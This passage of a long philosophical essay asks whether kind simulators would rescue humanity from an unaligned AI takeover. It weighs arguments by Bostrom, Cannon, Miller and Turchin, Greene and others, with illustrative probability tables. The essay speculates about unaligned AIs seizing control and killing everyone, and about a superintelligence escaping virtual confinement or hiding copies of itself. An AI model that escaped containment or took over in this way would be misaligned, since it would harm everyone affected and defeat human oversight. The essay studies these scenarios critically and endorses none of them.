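Cannon assumes the first two are false, which leaves the third. The conclusion of a parallel argument, based on Bostrom's, is that a superhuman civilization probably created our world. Cannon says none of this proves that the creators are compassionate. He offers it as a reason for people who already trust in humanity's long-term future to trust in compassionate creators as well.

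The argument depends on a link between compassion and widely shared power. In earlier versions, Cannon argued that if millions of people could each destroy a planet, their civilization would last only if practically none of them wanted to. In the current version, a superhuman civilization that spreads power widely must cooperate to a degree "practically indistinguishable from compassion". *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving* (2021) argues that we must spread power because superintelligences are unpredictable and sharing power forces them to cooperate. That is reasonable advice, but it gives us no reason to think that our simulators' ancestors followed it.

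Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, finds Cannon's step from destructive capacity to compassion "hardly convincing". He adds that the logic works only if "probably" means a chance above 50%, but people in a survey used the word for chances from 45% to 85%. Cannon could fix that by defining the word, but Wójtowicz's question about who is supposed to receive the compassion would be harder to answer. In Cannon's account, powerful beings cooperate because they could otherwise destroy one another, but simulated people can't threaten their simulators. Similarly, humans cooperate in societies of hundreds of millions but still farm animals by the billion.

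Two of Cannon's older versions did address how creators would treat their creations. In one, a mature civilization connects its own experience with that of the people it creates, and so comes to feel for them. In the other, simulators treat us at least as well as they expect their own simulators to treat them. This might motivate even a selfish simulator, but only if it believed that it was being simulated too and that its simulator would judge it by how it treated us.

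A more basic problem is that an unaligned AI in control of its world is a singleton. Cannon excludes singletons by assumption, so his argument can't show that our simulator isn't one. In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) does warn against assuming that a superintelligence's goals will be compatible with ours. He gives this warning even though he thinks there are real limits to Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, he thinks a simple mind can't have a complex goal.

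Cannon, in *Technological Uniformity Saves the Simulation*, argues that civilizations tend to converge on the same useful technologies, much as octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes. If we ever run ancestor-simulations, he reasons, others probably have too, unless their physics or values are radically different from ours. This makes it more likely that simulators exist. But if civilizations with many different values all find simulations useful, we can infer little about a civilization's values from the fact that it runs one.

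### Why simulators might not resemble us

Bostrom doubts that anyone can estimate how likely our simulators are to resemble us without speculating about their motives. He notes that simulators might create people very unlike their own ancestors, in worlds very unlike their own. The argument from ancestry applies only to simulators who are recreating something like their own past, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to think we are in that kind of simulation.

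Even simulators descended from people like us might have changed a great deal. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a mature civilization might regard many human desires as silly, perhaps including the desire to run ancestor-simulations. If we are in a simulation, whoever runs it has either kept the human interest in history or found some other reason to simulate people. In either case, we can infer little about whether they have kept human sympathy, since a historian can be fascinated by the people of the past without caring much about their welfare.

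In Miller and Turchin's *Our Reality*, the unaligned simulator's motive doesn't depend on human values. It may meet other AIs as it expands through space, and predicting what they are likely to want would help it decide how many resources to devote to defence, avoid some wars, and perhaps make deals before contact. Evolved species will have built many of those AIs, and there are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than possible AIs, so it makes sense to start by simulating the species. The simulator doesn't run the finished AIs, because they might be dangerous and other superintelligences might consider running them a hostile act. To save computing power, it fakes most of the cosmos, most of human history and perhaps many of the people.

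In *Why Now?* (2012), Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had already suggested that superintelligences might simulate one another's origins. He imagined superintelligences that are too far apart to talk, so they simulate possible partners and converse with the simulations. To find interesting partners, they would run a history up to the creation of a superintelligence, go back a little, change something, and run it forward again. Tallinn did not say that these superintelligences were unaligned, and the method would suit kind ones equally well.

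### Testing the evidence for an unaligned simulator

Miller and Turchin support their hypothesis with a long list of observations, but many of these are about as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. For example, they argue that we see no aliens because the simulator wants species that develop without interference. But we would also expect to see none in base reality if intelligent life is rare. And if the simulation copies the real universe faithfully, the absence of visible aliens suggests that the AI has few rivals to meet and so little reason to run the simulation. Their post lists the rarity of intelligent life among eight reasons its thesis might be false.

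The evidence from physics is no better. The post counts the complexity of our world in favour of the hypothesis, because the AI needs an accurate model. It also counts the simplicity of the underlying laws, because the AI needs a model that takes little compute to run, but it acknowledges that this second point weakens the first. One commenter objected that a simulation built for a single purpose should have physics much better suited to that purpose than our physics is.

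Humanity is racing to build AI that might destroy it. According to the post, this is because unaligned AIs vary much more than aligned ones, so the simulator needs a bigger sample of them and concentrates on reckless species. But competition between companies and countries would produce the same race in base reality. The post also argues that history makes poor entertainment because it has no satisfying plot and is full of atrocities. That may be evidence against a simulator who wants a good story, but a simulation run by a historian would have no plot either.

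Some of the evidence would fit a kind simulator just as well. Another commenter pointed out that an aligned AI expanding through space would also want to know whom it might meet. The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested in the same discussion that a civilization might be simulating others to see how they approach philosophy, in case its own methods miss something. He thought the suffering in those simulations might be worth it if the results prevented something worse elsewhere. Our living shortly before advanced AI doesn't rule out any of these motives.

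The weakest step in the hypothesis is from an AI that wants to predict its rivals to an AI that creates billions of conscious people. Harris argues that a civilization could gather intelligence with fewer resources by simulating shorter histories without conscious beings. A commenter made the same point by noting that engineers simulate cars without modelling every molecule. Another replied that predicting what people will build may require simulating their brains in some detail, and that this could take few resources if the simulator left out nearly everything else. This is plausible, but such a simulation would also contain fewer people. If it had only 1,000 conscious people, it would have to run eight million times to contain as many as are alive today.

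An AI could also learn only so much by repeating the exercise. Suppose it wants to know what share of species like ours build unaligned AIs, and the true figure is one half. After 10,000 independent runs, its estimate would typically be off by about half a percentage point, and after a million, by about a twentieth of a point. The AI might need far more runs to study rare outcomes or many different kinds of species, but it would eventually do better to use the computing power for its main goal.

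Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or reset once humans either lose control to an AI or make sure that they never build one. If they are right, nobody in the simulation will be able to confirm it. Their hypothesis is coherent and gives an unaligned AI a believable reason to simulate us, but most of the evidence for it supports only the weaker claim that somebody might find this period interesting.

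### What share of simulators would be kind?

Philosophy Bear's argument from ancestry includes the condition that malign AI doesn't take over. This condition matters because an AI that destroys its civilization could still run simulations. It would have the civilization's computers and could build many more. The share of kind simulators therefore depends on how often civilizations keep control of their AIs, and on whether those civilizations or the AIs that took over run more simulations of people like us in this period.

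Suppose that 100 civilizations reach the point of building advanced AI. Fifty of them keep human-like values and run 10 simulations each, for a total of 500. The other fifty fall to unaligned AIs, which run 1,000 each, for a total of 50,000. Simulators with human-like values then run 500 of the 50,500 simulations, or about 1%. If they run 1,000 each and the unaligned AIs run 10, their share is about 99%, even though half of the civilizations still succeed at alignment.

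| Civilizations that keep human-like values | Simulations run by each | Civilizations lost to unaligned AI | Simulations run by each | Share run by kind simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 99% |
| 99 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

The third row shows that a high success rate alone offers little comfort. Even if 99 civilizations in 100 solve alignment, a single unaligned AI that runs a hundred times as many simulations as each of them would reduce the share run by kind simulators to about half. These figures assume that every simulation contains the same number of people. If the unaligned AIs fake most of the people in their simulations, a larger share of the people who are actually simulated would live under kind simulators.

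Nobody knows any of these numbers, because we have never observed another civilization and don't yet know how our own will turn out. Harris expects there is no meaningful way to estimate how many simulations a willing civilization would run. We can still say what would raise or lower these numbers.

Ethical scruples reduce only the number of simulations that kind civilizations run. The more a civilization cares about simulated people, the more it will hesitate to put them through a history like ours, while an unaligned AI would have no such hesitation. Harris's argument about termination, by contrast, applies to any simulator that wants to survive. However, kind civilizations might have projects that require enormous numbers of simulations, such as resurrecting the dead or perhaps pursuing diversity utilitarianism. The scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your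 life* also depends on successful civilizations simulating so many young species that more species build advanced AI inside simulations than outside. These projects could easily need more simulations than an AI needs to survey its rivals, though both the projects and the survey are speculative.

If simulators of both types run the same number of simulations each, as in the last row of the table, the share of kind simulators equals the success rate of alignment. Somebody who thinks that 90% of civilizations lose control of their AIs should then expect only 10% of these simulations to have kind simulators. This is a problem for the intervention claim, because the harder alignment is, the more reason people have to hope for rescue and the fewer kind simulators there are likely to be.

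### Does living at the dawn of advanced AI make a difference?

In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to their supposed simulator, Miller and Turchin call it suspiciously convenient that they are alive just now. Many others who write about this subject share the suspicion. If simulators are especially interested in the arrival of advanced AI, they might run this period far more often than any other.

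Bostrom makes a similar point about individuals in his FAQ, under the question "What if one is Elon Musk?" An extremely influential person might wonder why they, out of billions of people, ended up in that position. Simulators might find famous people more interesting than ordinary ones and run partial simulations in which only a few key individuals are conscious. Famous people would then have a disproportionate share of all human experience, which would give them an extra reason to think they are simulated. Bostrom calls this kind of reasoning murky and says the extra reason applies only if the person is unwilling to attribute their position to chance.

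The same reasoning is weaker for a period than for a celebrity, because so many people live in the period. About 8 billion of the roughly 100 billion people ever born are alive now, so about 8% of all humans so far have seen the beginnings of advanced AI. Suppose that half of all simulated people live in this period because simulators favour it. Living now is then about six times as likely for a simulated person as for an unsimulated one, which would raise a one-third credence in the simulation hypothesis to about 75%. Even if every simulated person lived in this period, the ratio would be only about twelve. If simulators instead favour another period, such as ancient Rome, living now is evidence against being simulated.

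That calculation also relies on the Doomsday argument's assumption that each of us is a random member of all humanity, which the simulation argument doesn't need. The period could matter for a less controversial reason, which is that simulating a few decades takes far fewer resources than simulating all of human history. Simulators who wouldn't run the whole of history might still run this part of it many times, and that would raise the number of simulated people who live in circumstances like ours.

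A commenter on *Our Reality* explained why a simulator might concentrate on a few decades. Someone testing how well a poker program plays learns almost nothing by replaying hands it always folds, so they use their computing time on hands that could go either way. A simulator who wanted to know how civilizations turn out would likewise rerun the moments when the outcome was still uncertain, and the years before advanced AI may be the most uncertain.

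Tallinn's version makes the effect stronger, because the number of simulated histories grows exponentially as superintelligence approaches. But in that case, we should expect to be very close to the end. If the number of histories doubled every year, half of all simulated moments would fall in the final year and only about one in 16,000 would come more than 14 years before the end. Tallinn gave the talk in 2012, and more than 14 years later nobody has built a superintelligence. His audience would therefore have been in a very unusual position, which is what the hypothesis was supposed to explain away. If the number doubled only once a decade, nearly 40% of the moments would come that early and the audience's position would not be strange, but the moments would also be much less concentrated near the end.

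*Our Reality* argues that its readers' unusual interest in advanced AI is further evidence for the hypothesis. But everyone is unusual in some way, so a person who picks the trait afterwards can always find a coincidence to explain. The post also advises Sam Altman and Elon Musk to give its thesis much less credence than other people should, because someone in such an exciting role is more likely to be a player in a simulation built for entertainment. Bostrom's reasoning gives the same people more reason to think they are simulated. These views are compatible, because being famous could make a simulation more likely and an unaligned simulator less likely.

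The timing matters to the intervention claim mainly because it may increase the chance that we are simulated. A kind civilization, a curious historian and an unaligned AI could all have reasons to study the years in which a species builds its first advanced AIs. To use the timing as evidence about the simulators' values, we would need to know which of them simulates this period more often, which nobody knows.

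## What would simulators do about an unaligned AI?

Simulators with human-like values could let an unaligned AI kill everyone in the simulation. Medical researchers generally care about their patients, yet in many trials they give half of them a placebo, because giving the real drug to anyone who looked ill would ruin the trial. They also stop a trial early if the treatment is plainly hurting people. How simulators responded to an AI would likewise depend on both their values and their reasons for running the simulation.

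The simulators' response would also depend on whether they thought the people in their program could feel anything. If they didn't, even kind simulators would see nobody to rescue. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gives a probability of about 40% that, if it becomes feasible to simulate whole societies of conscious people, humans will run thousands of such simulations without believing that anyone inside is conscious. The estimate is about our own future, but our simulators could have made the same mistake.

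### The possible responses

Simulators who noticed an unaligned AI could stop it, rewind the simulation, keep watching, or end the simulation, perhaps after moving the people somewhere safe. They could take as long as they needed to decide, because pausing the program would freeze the AI along with everything else. Noticing the AI in time might be harder. A simulator running thousands of human histories per second could not watch them all, and would need software that recognized a takeover and paused the run.

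People who hope for rescue usually imagine the simulators stopping the AI. The simulators could delete it, change its goals or make its computers fail, and life would continue for everyone else.

Rewinding might save nearly everyone or very few people, depending on how far back the simulators went. If they returned to a save point ten minutes earlier, almost everyone would survive but lose ten minutes of memories. The AI would still be there, though, and would probably do the same thing again unless the simulators also changed something. The further back they went to find a world without the AI, the more people would be missing from the restored world.

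Even if the simulators only watched, the deaths an unaligned AI caused might not be permanent. Bostrom (2024) notes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that if we are simulated, it might well be possible to continue the lives of people who have died in the simulation. Simulators could let the AI kill everyone and restore them afterwards from stored data. Some philosophers would say that the restored people were only copies. That objection is weaker for people who were already running on a computer, since moving a program to another machine doesn't ordinarily make it a different program.

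### What each purpose predicts

| Purpose of the simulation | Likely response to an unaligned AI | Fate of the people here |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how AI turns out | Watch until the result is in, then end the run | Death, unless the simulators preserve them |
| Testing an AI | Stop the AI once it has failed, then end the run | Death, unless the simulators preserve them |
| Entertainment | Whatever the audience prefers | Unpredictable |
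| Reviving the dead or creating varied lives | Let events take their course and move people when they die | Survival elsewhere |

Simulators doing research have the clearest reason not to interfere. Greene (2018) calls this the relevance problem in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. If researchers modify a simulation, it may no longer help answer the question they are studying. For example, simulators who wanted to know how often unaligned AIs wipe out their makers would learn nothing by stopping every AI that tried.

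Interference can only spoil data that the simulators haven't collected yet. If they want to know whether a species like ours builds an unaligned AI, they could inspect the AI when it is first switched on, while everyone is still alive, and then rescue us without losing the data they wanted. If they want to know how such an AI defeats its makers, they have to wait until it has done so, and if they want to know what it does with a galaxy, they may have to wait millions of years.

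*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* predicts that simulations of the first advanced AI will end shortly after it appears. If they ended sooner, the simulators would miss the most interesting data, and if they ran much longer, they would need enormously more resources. On this account, a benevolent AI might merge with its creator, while the simulators would turn off or punish an evil one. Turning off or punishing the AI would not by itself save anybody. Bostrom also mentions that a simulation might run until somebody builds superintelligence. In that case, each year of delay would use more of the simulators' computing power and give us another year of life.

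Research might also account for most simulations. Greene points out that someone studying the causes of the First World War would have to simulate it many times with different starting conditions and look for trends, whereas someone who wants entertainment needs to run it only once or a few times. He concludes only that we are at least as likely to be in a research simulation as in one made for entertainment, but even that makes it less likely that simulators would rescue us.

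Simulators might also hold back out of respect for our choices. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that guarantees it. They might refuse because the serum would disrespect the child's autonomy, while still hoping the child chooses the farm. Simulators could similarly leave AI alignment to us while hoping we learn to do it. But parents who refuse the serum would still pull their child out of the way of a tractor. Respect for our choices therefore explains only why simulators might not force us to be careful, not why they would fail to rescue us from an unaligned AI.

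In simulations built to test an AI, the people are there only to make the AI's world convincing. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* suggests that simulators might confine a new AI to a virtual world to see how it behaves, which could take from ten to thousands of simulations. An AI that improves itself might test each new version in the same way. A scheme like Matolcsi's could take trillions of simulations if it had to make every potentially hostile AI doubt that its world is real.

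The testers would have no reason to let the AI finish killing everyone, because one unmistakable attempt would be enough to fail it. They would then have no further use for the simulated world, which would still be full of survivors. Kind testers could keep it running for the survivors' sake, while indifferent ones would switch it off. However, kind testers would also have the strongest reason to fill the test with people who only seem conscious, if such people could fool the AI. A conscious person should therefore be less confident of being in a kind tester's simulation.

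Simulators who want entertainment can interfere freely because they have no data to spoil. An audience might enjoy either a last-minute rescue or a massacre. If the simulation is a game about saving the world from the AI, removing the AI would annoy the players. Saad observes that a game might shut down once somebody meets its victory condition, so the people who defeated the AI could be terminated as a result.

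*Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (Katsamakas, 2023) considers simulators who sell access to a simulated universe, perhaps by subscription. An operator dissatisfied with the results could shut the universe down or restart it under different rules. If customers paid to visit the human world and an AI wiped out humanity, the company would have a commercial reason to restore a recent backup. That might save us even if the company had no compassion for us.

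People have the best prospects in a simulation that exists to revive the dead. According to *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, each person in such a simulation relives their original life and then wakes up in a much more interesting world. The simulation eventually ends, but the simulators save every mind in it. They would not need to stop an unaligned AI, because its victims would wake up in that world too, like people who died of old age. Simulators who create varied lives and have an afterlife ready for everyone would not need to stop it either.

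Simulators trying to recreate the past accurately might stop an AI from wiping out humanity if they descend from us, because no AI did so in the original history. But the simulators could also be aliens who found human DNA long after our extinction and decided to recreate us. If an AI caused that extinction, they would have to let the takeover happen to keep the history accurate.

### Ending the run to save computing power

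Simulators might end our world for reasons unrelated to its purpose. In 2003, Bostrom suggested that simulating even one mature civilization might take too much computing power. If so, he wrote, we should expect the simulators to terminate our simulation when we are about to become such a civilization. A mature civilization would have enormous computers, and the simulators would have to use their own computers to do the work of every machine whose results they could not fake.

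By Bostrom's highest estimate, the brains of 8 billion people together perform about 10^27 operations per second, while his planet-sized computer would perform 10^42. Reproducing everything that one such machine did would therefore take about a quadrillion times as much computing power as simulating all our minds. Our existing machines may already add noticeably to the simulators' computing load. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* puts the computers behind the digital currency Bitcoin at about 10^23 operations per second in 2019, roughly an eighth of Bostrom's lowest estimate for all living brains.

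Simulators who wanted to save computing power would have no particular objection to unaligned AI. An AI that served us well could take more computing power to simulate. If it filled the solar system with computers on which trillions of happy people lived, the simulators would have to simulate all those people. If an unaligned AI filled the solar system with paperclips instead, the simulators could store them in highly compressed form, because the paperclips would be nearly identical.

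The gentler options in Bostrom's 2025 FAQ are to cap a civilization's computing power or to end the civilization without ending the individuals in it. Under a cap, each attempt to build a bigger computer might fail for what looked like an ordinary engineering reason. A low enough cap could keep an AI from becoming dangerous. But the simulators would set the cap to suit their budget, and an AI could probably kill 8 billion people with far less computing power than a mature civilization uses.

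Preserving the individuals should take relatively little computing power. Simulators who could no longer support a planet-sized computer could switch it off and keep all 8 billion of us running with about a quadrillionth of the computing power. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* notes that they could also run an afterlife slowly to reduce the computing power it needs. Simulators who cared about us would presumably recognize that saving computing power is a good reason to end a civilization that uses a lot of it, but a very poor reason to kill its people.

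### Greene's argument about simulation technology

Harris's case for expecting few ancestor-simulations builds on Greene's argument that they are especially dangerous to their creators. If you used your computer to simulate yourself working on that computer, the simulated computer would have to contain another simulation of you at your computer, and so on, so the program would never finish. Greene calls this the hanging problem. Simulators of human history would face it if the people inside built similar machines, and even a few layers of simulation might use so much computing power that the simulators could not run many histories at once. Programmers today usually terminate a program that loops forever or exhausts its resources, and simulators might terminate our simulation for the same reasons.

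The simulators could instead modify the simulation, for example by changing its physics so that the necessary computers don't work, or by changing people's minds so that nobody wants to build them. Greene says that programmers today find it simpler and safer to terminate a program and restart it, but concedes that advanced programmers might not. He considers relevance a more serious problem, because a historian would learn little about real people by studying people whose desires the historian had altered.

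We could not make ourselves safe by forbidding simulations within our simulations. If we programmed ours to end just before the people inside started their own, we would have evidence that our simulators had done the same to us. If we permitted a certain number of layers, we might be in the last one. Starting our own simulations would also sharply raise the odds that we are simulated, as Kipping found.

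Greene illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past. Each simulation takes a few seconds and seems completely real from the inside. The program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run the program. Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is in base reality and −1 if she is simulated, because it would end her life. Not running it has a value of 0.

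The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so they will probably all make the same choice. If there are a million of them and everyone runs the program, one Margaret gains 1, a million lose 1, and the average result is very close to −1. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what you should expect if you learned you had chosen it, she should not run the program.

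Causal decision theory, in which only an act's effects matter, is harder to apply to this case. If Margaret expects to run the program, she should think she is simulated and that running it will kill her. If she expects not to run it, she should think she is probably the original and that running it would be safe. Some causal decision theorists conclude that neither choice is stable. Greene thinks it would be irrational to run the program. He adds that if Margaret is sure she will refrain, for reasons that would also persuade the original Margaret, she can infer that she is not in one of these simulations.

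We don't know whether our simulators would end the run as Margaret does. Greene thinks this uncertainty makes little difference, because scientists don't carry out an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. Suppose a safety review had found a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a giant implosion. With 8 billion people in the world, that is an average of 80,000 deaths, and Greene says the rewards would have had to be extreme for the research to continue.

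Greene also considers the hope that the simulators would upload us to paradise when the simulation ended, perhaps because they felt morally obliged to. He compares this hope to speculative theology and answers that people's moral beliefs already differ so widely that we can't predict those of a mature civilization. This objection applies even to simulators who share our values, since humans disagree about what we would owe to people we had simulated.

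Greene limits the argument to ancestor-simulations, which he says create an unlimited demand for computing power because they can contain further ancestor-simulations. Other developments, such as a larger population or a colony on another planet, would also take more computing power to simulate, but he argues that their demands are limited and, in principle, predictable. He says the same of a giant computer that proves theorems or simulates billions of blissful people.

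This reply is not convincing. A computer inside our world can perform only so many operations per second, whatever program it runs, and any simulations within its simulations have to share that total. The simulators might find it easier to fake the results of some programs than others, but the size of our computers would still limit how much computing the simulators have to do. If they would end a simulation because it needs too much computing power, the danger comes from building very large computers for almost any purpose.

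That makes Greene's argument more relevant to AI, since an unaligned AI would probably build very large computers even if it had no interest in history. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* predicts that a new superintelligence would also run simulations of its own origins. If the AI killed us before it took too much computing power to simulate, termination would come too late to help us. If it reached that point first, the simulators would terminate us along with it unless they moved us out of the simulation.

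*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* points out that we can guess what our simulators would do from what we would do, as Greene does, only if they are somewhat like us. If they are completely alien, our own decision about whether to end nested simulations is much weaker evidence of theirs. People who hope for rescue already assume that the simulators share our values, so they can't easily use this point to dismiss Greene's warning.

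### Ending the run out of fear or mercy

Saad adds two reasons why simulators with human-like values might end a simulation. One is fear that a superintelligence would escape. Researchers in our world disagree about whether anyone could safely confine a superintelligence to a virtual environment, since it might find an escape route that its makers had overlooked. Simulators might have the same worry and end any simulation in which a superintelligence appeared or seemed likely to appear, so they might end our world before the AI had harmed anyone.

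This fear makes more sense if the simulators are only slightly more advanced than the AI. A mature civilization would probably have its own superintelligences and could inspect every part of a paused simulation. It could then delete the AI and leave the people alone. But the AI might have hidden copies of itself in other machines, or altered the people in ways that are hard to detect. A farmer who finds bird flu in a few birds may cull the whole flock, including birds that look healthy, and cautious simulators might treat us the same way.

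The other reason is mercy. Saad suggests simulators might end a simulation because it contained too much of something bad, such as suffering. If they would, he infers, we should think extinction more likely and vast future suffering less likely than we otherwise would. This could matter if an unaligned AI created huge numbers of digital minds and made them miserable.

Saad also discusses moral theories that give more weight to preventing bad outcomes than to creating good ones. On such a theory, ending a world could be right even if its future would contain more happiness than suffering. Some humans accept such theories, so simulators could end our world because of their human-like values. However, they would rarely need to, because they could stop the suffering and keep the people alive.

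### Replacing failed worlds

A forum participant imagined a happier form of termination. In this story, humans in base reality have built a friendly AI and asked it to simulate earlier eras out of respect for their past. The historical records are incomplete, so each simulation differs slightly from what happened, and in some, people fail to align their AI. The humans end those simulations and replace them with paradises. The participant did not present this as a prediction and could imagine hundreds of other stories about why someone might simulate us.

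The paradise would save us only if we woke up there, not if the simulators filled it with new people. Under total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's happiness, so the two outcomes are equally good if the new people are as numerous and as happy as we would have been. Simulators who accepted this well-known human moral theory could therefore let all of us die and believe that they had put things right.

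The participant noticed the strange implication that utilitarians inside such a simulation should build an unaligned AI on purpose to bring about paradise. But this works only if the simulators treat worlds that fail better than worlds that succeed. Simulators who cared about us would presumably offer successful worlds something at least as good, and they would have good reason not to reward people for causing a disaster.

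### Choosing how the world starts

Simulators could also protect us by preventing an unaligned AI from ever being built. Bostrom points out that they could choose whether and when superintelligence appears in our world. They might start with a slightly more cautious species, or arrange for the first dangerous AI project to run out of money. People inside the simulation would see only an ordinary history in which AI had turned out well.

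Simulators might have selfish reasons to prefer that we build an aligned AI. Bostrom considers what superintelligences elsewhere, including any simulators, might want from an AI that we build. Human values are fairly easy to satisfy, since most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI aligned with us might therefore be easier to live alongside than one that wanted everything it could get. But if unaligned AIs usually end up with the same goal, and the existing superintelligences are mostly unaligned AIs with that goal, they might prefer that we fail to align ours.

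Other simulators would choose a dangerous starting point. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* describes simulations that aliens might run to find out why they see no other civilizations. The aliens would pick conditions that made a catastrophe likely, such as a nuclear arms race between two powers, and see how often the civilization destroyed itself. The unaligned simulator in *Our Reality* prefers reckless species for a similar reason.

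If history is too complicated to predict without simulating it, even kind simulators might have to run some unsafe histories to find a safe one. Suppose they run 100 histories with equal populations up to the arrival of advanced AI, and only 10 turn out well. If they continue those 10 and end the rest, 90% of the people who live through this period are in worlds that the simulators end.

The proportion would fall below 1% if the simulators then ran each of the 10 good histories another 1,000 times. But they would learn nothing new from exact repetitions, and changing a history enough to make it interesting might bring back the unaligned AI.

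## Does history show whether simulators intervene?

If our world is a simulation, its simulators did not prevent the plagues, earthquakes and genocides that have killed hundreds of millions of people, though they presumably could have. Anyone who expects them to stop an unaligned AI needs to explain why they let these disasters happen.

This is a version of the problem of evil, the question of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow terrible things. Facal asks the same question about simulators, who would be nearly all-powerful and all-knowing within their simulation. If they had the knowledge and power to help, they must not have wanted to, or not enough.

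Religious believers often explain murder and war by saying that God gave people free will and some of them misuse it. That doesn't explain natural evils such as the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people. In a simulation, the simulators would be responsible for the earthquake too, because they either invented the rules by which the Earth's crust moves or copied them from another world, and then let the earthquake happen.

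### Three conclusions from the same suffering

Facal's argument has three premises:

1. Only cooperative civilizations can make simulations of whole worlds.
2. Cooperative civilizations become benevolent and widen their moral circle, probably far enough to include conscious simulated people.
3. Benevolent simulators would most likely not inflict widespread suffering on the people they simulate.

Since our world contains widespread suffering, Facal concludes that it is probably not a simulation.

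The evidence that moral circles widen comes from evolution and history. Members of a cooperative species must have some concern for one another, or cooperation would break down. As their groups grow and split, they extend this concern to more distant people. Over the past few centuries, one country after another has abolished slavery and torture and given women the vote, and many have begun to protect animals. Facal admits there are setbacks but expects any long-lived cooperative civilization to develop in roughly this way.

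That is a lot to infer from the history of one species. The first premise also leaves out simulators that are unaligned AIs, as Cannon's argument did. The argument therefore works better against kind simulators than against simulators in general.

Some made-up figures show the effect. Suppose you think there is a one-third chance that we are simulated and, if we are, an 80% chance that our simulators are kind. Suppose also that kind simulators would make a world with this much suffering only one time in ten, while indifferent simulators would always make one and an unsimulated world would always contain this much. Taking the suffering into account should then lower your credence that we are simulated from 33% to 12%, and your credence that the simulators are kind, if they exist, from 80% to 29%. The chance that we have kind simulators falls from 27% to 3.5%.

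One of the excuses Facal considers is that simulators might be able to set the starting conditions but not intervene afterwards. Facal replies that moral simulators would have included an automatic stop in case the suffering became unbearable, though a reviewer of the paper pointed out that we may not have reached that point. Neither possibility would help us against an AI, because simulators who can't intervene couldn't rescue us, and an automatic stop would end our lives along with the simulation.

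The simulators may also not have intervened because our world runs much faster than theirs. If a thousand of our years passed in one second of their time, they might not have noticed yet that anything was wrong. But at that speed, an AI takeover that lasted a year would be over in a thousandth of a second of their time, probably long before they noticed it.

Simulators might also think that our suffering serves a greater good, for example if studying us taught them how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. Facal answers that they could have used simulated people who felt nothing. Facal also argues that every excuse adds a detail to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less likely, whereas the claim that we aren't simulated needs no excuse. This is true of each excuse alone, but kind simulators need only one good excuse, so the probabilities add up. If there were ten excuses, each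 with a 3% chance of being true, and no two could be true together, there would be a 30% chance that one of them was true.

The futurist David Wood reaches a similar conclusion in Mindplex's *The Astonishing Vastness of Mind Space* (2023). He thinks simulators would create conscious people only in worlds where everyone's experience was overwhelmingly positive. If they wanted to know whether Europe could have avoided the First World War, they could fill the simulation with intelligent people who weren't conscious and who showed grief without feeling it. Nearly all conscious beings who see a world like ours would then be in base reality. Wood calls this conclusion tentative because it assumes that alien minds, which he has no right to think he understands, share an ethical view he admires.

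He also mentions the more unsettling possibility that we are in a simulation where only people with good lives are conscious. The simulators would then not be cruel, but anyone whose life has been mostly misery knows that this possibility is false.

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, is less inclined to assume that simulators would be kind. Judging them by the world they made, he concludes that they either can't prevent its evils or prefer not to. He thinks the second is more likely, since someone who can create a world can probably also adjust it. They could have given Hitler a heart attack, for instance, without anyone suspecting a miracle. Schwitzgebel infers that if we have creators, they are cruel or at best grossly irresponsible. He thinks this would make our world worse than one in which the same suffering came from indifferent nature, just as a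 child's death from murder or neglect is worse than one from an unforeseeable accident.

Theologians have long had answers to this kind of reasoning. Leibniz held that God had created the best of all possible worlds, so removing any evil would make things worse overall. Schwitzgebel, following Hume, replies that this view might be reasonable for someone who already knew that the creator was good, but that nobody would arrive at it by looking at the world. Those who hope for rescue have no independent proof that the simulators are good, so they have to judge by looking at the world.

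The simulators might still have prevented many disasters that we know nothing about. If a man who would have been worse than Hitler died of a heart attack at 25, he isn't in the history books. The record therefore rules out simulators who can and will stop every genocide, but not simulators who stop nine in ten. Anyone relying on the less dependable kind has to hope that they don't let the AI through.

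### What could be said for the simulators

Philosophy Bear defends the simulators by setting a low standard, on which a good person is someone who doesn't cause others substantial harm without a strong enough justification. Philosophy Bear imagines complaining to a simulator, who asks whether you would prefer never to have existed. If you say no, she explains that her computing budget is limited and that she gets it only because the simulation serves some purpose in her world. If she spent it on blissful lives, she would lose the funding. She says she has made sure that the lives she creates are worth living on balance, perhaps by simulating the most miserable ones only sparsely or by giving those people an afterlife. She argues that she hasn't wronged you, because your only alternative was not to exist.

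Parents who have a child in a poor country could offer a similar defence, and few people would call them wicked. But parents also have duties to a child once it exists. More importantly, this defence gives the simulator no reason to rescue us. If an AI killed everyone quickly and painlessly, our lives up to that point would still have been worth living, so her defence would still hold.

A simulator might intervene if she thought death itself was a harm. Epicurus thought it wasn't, but Philosophy Bear expects most people would disagree with him after careful thought. However, everyone born before 1900 has died. If the simulators are kind and consider death a serious harm, then either the dead are in an afterlife or the simulators have a strong reason for allowing death, and that reason might also apply to deaths caused by an AI.

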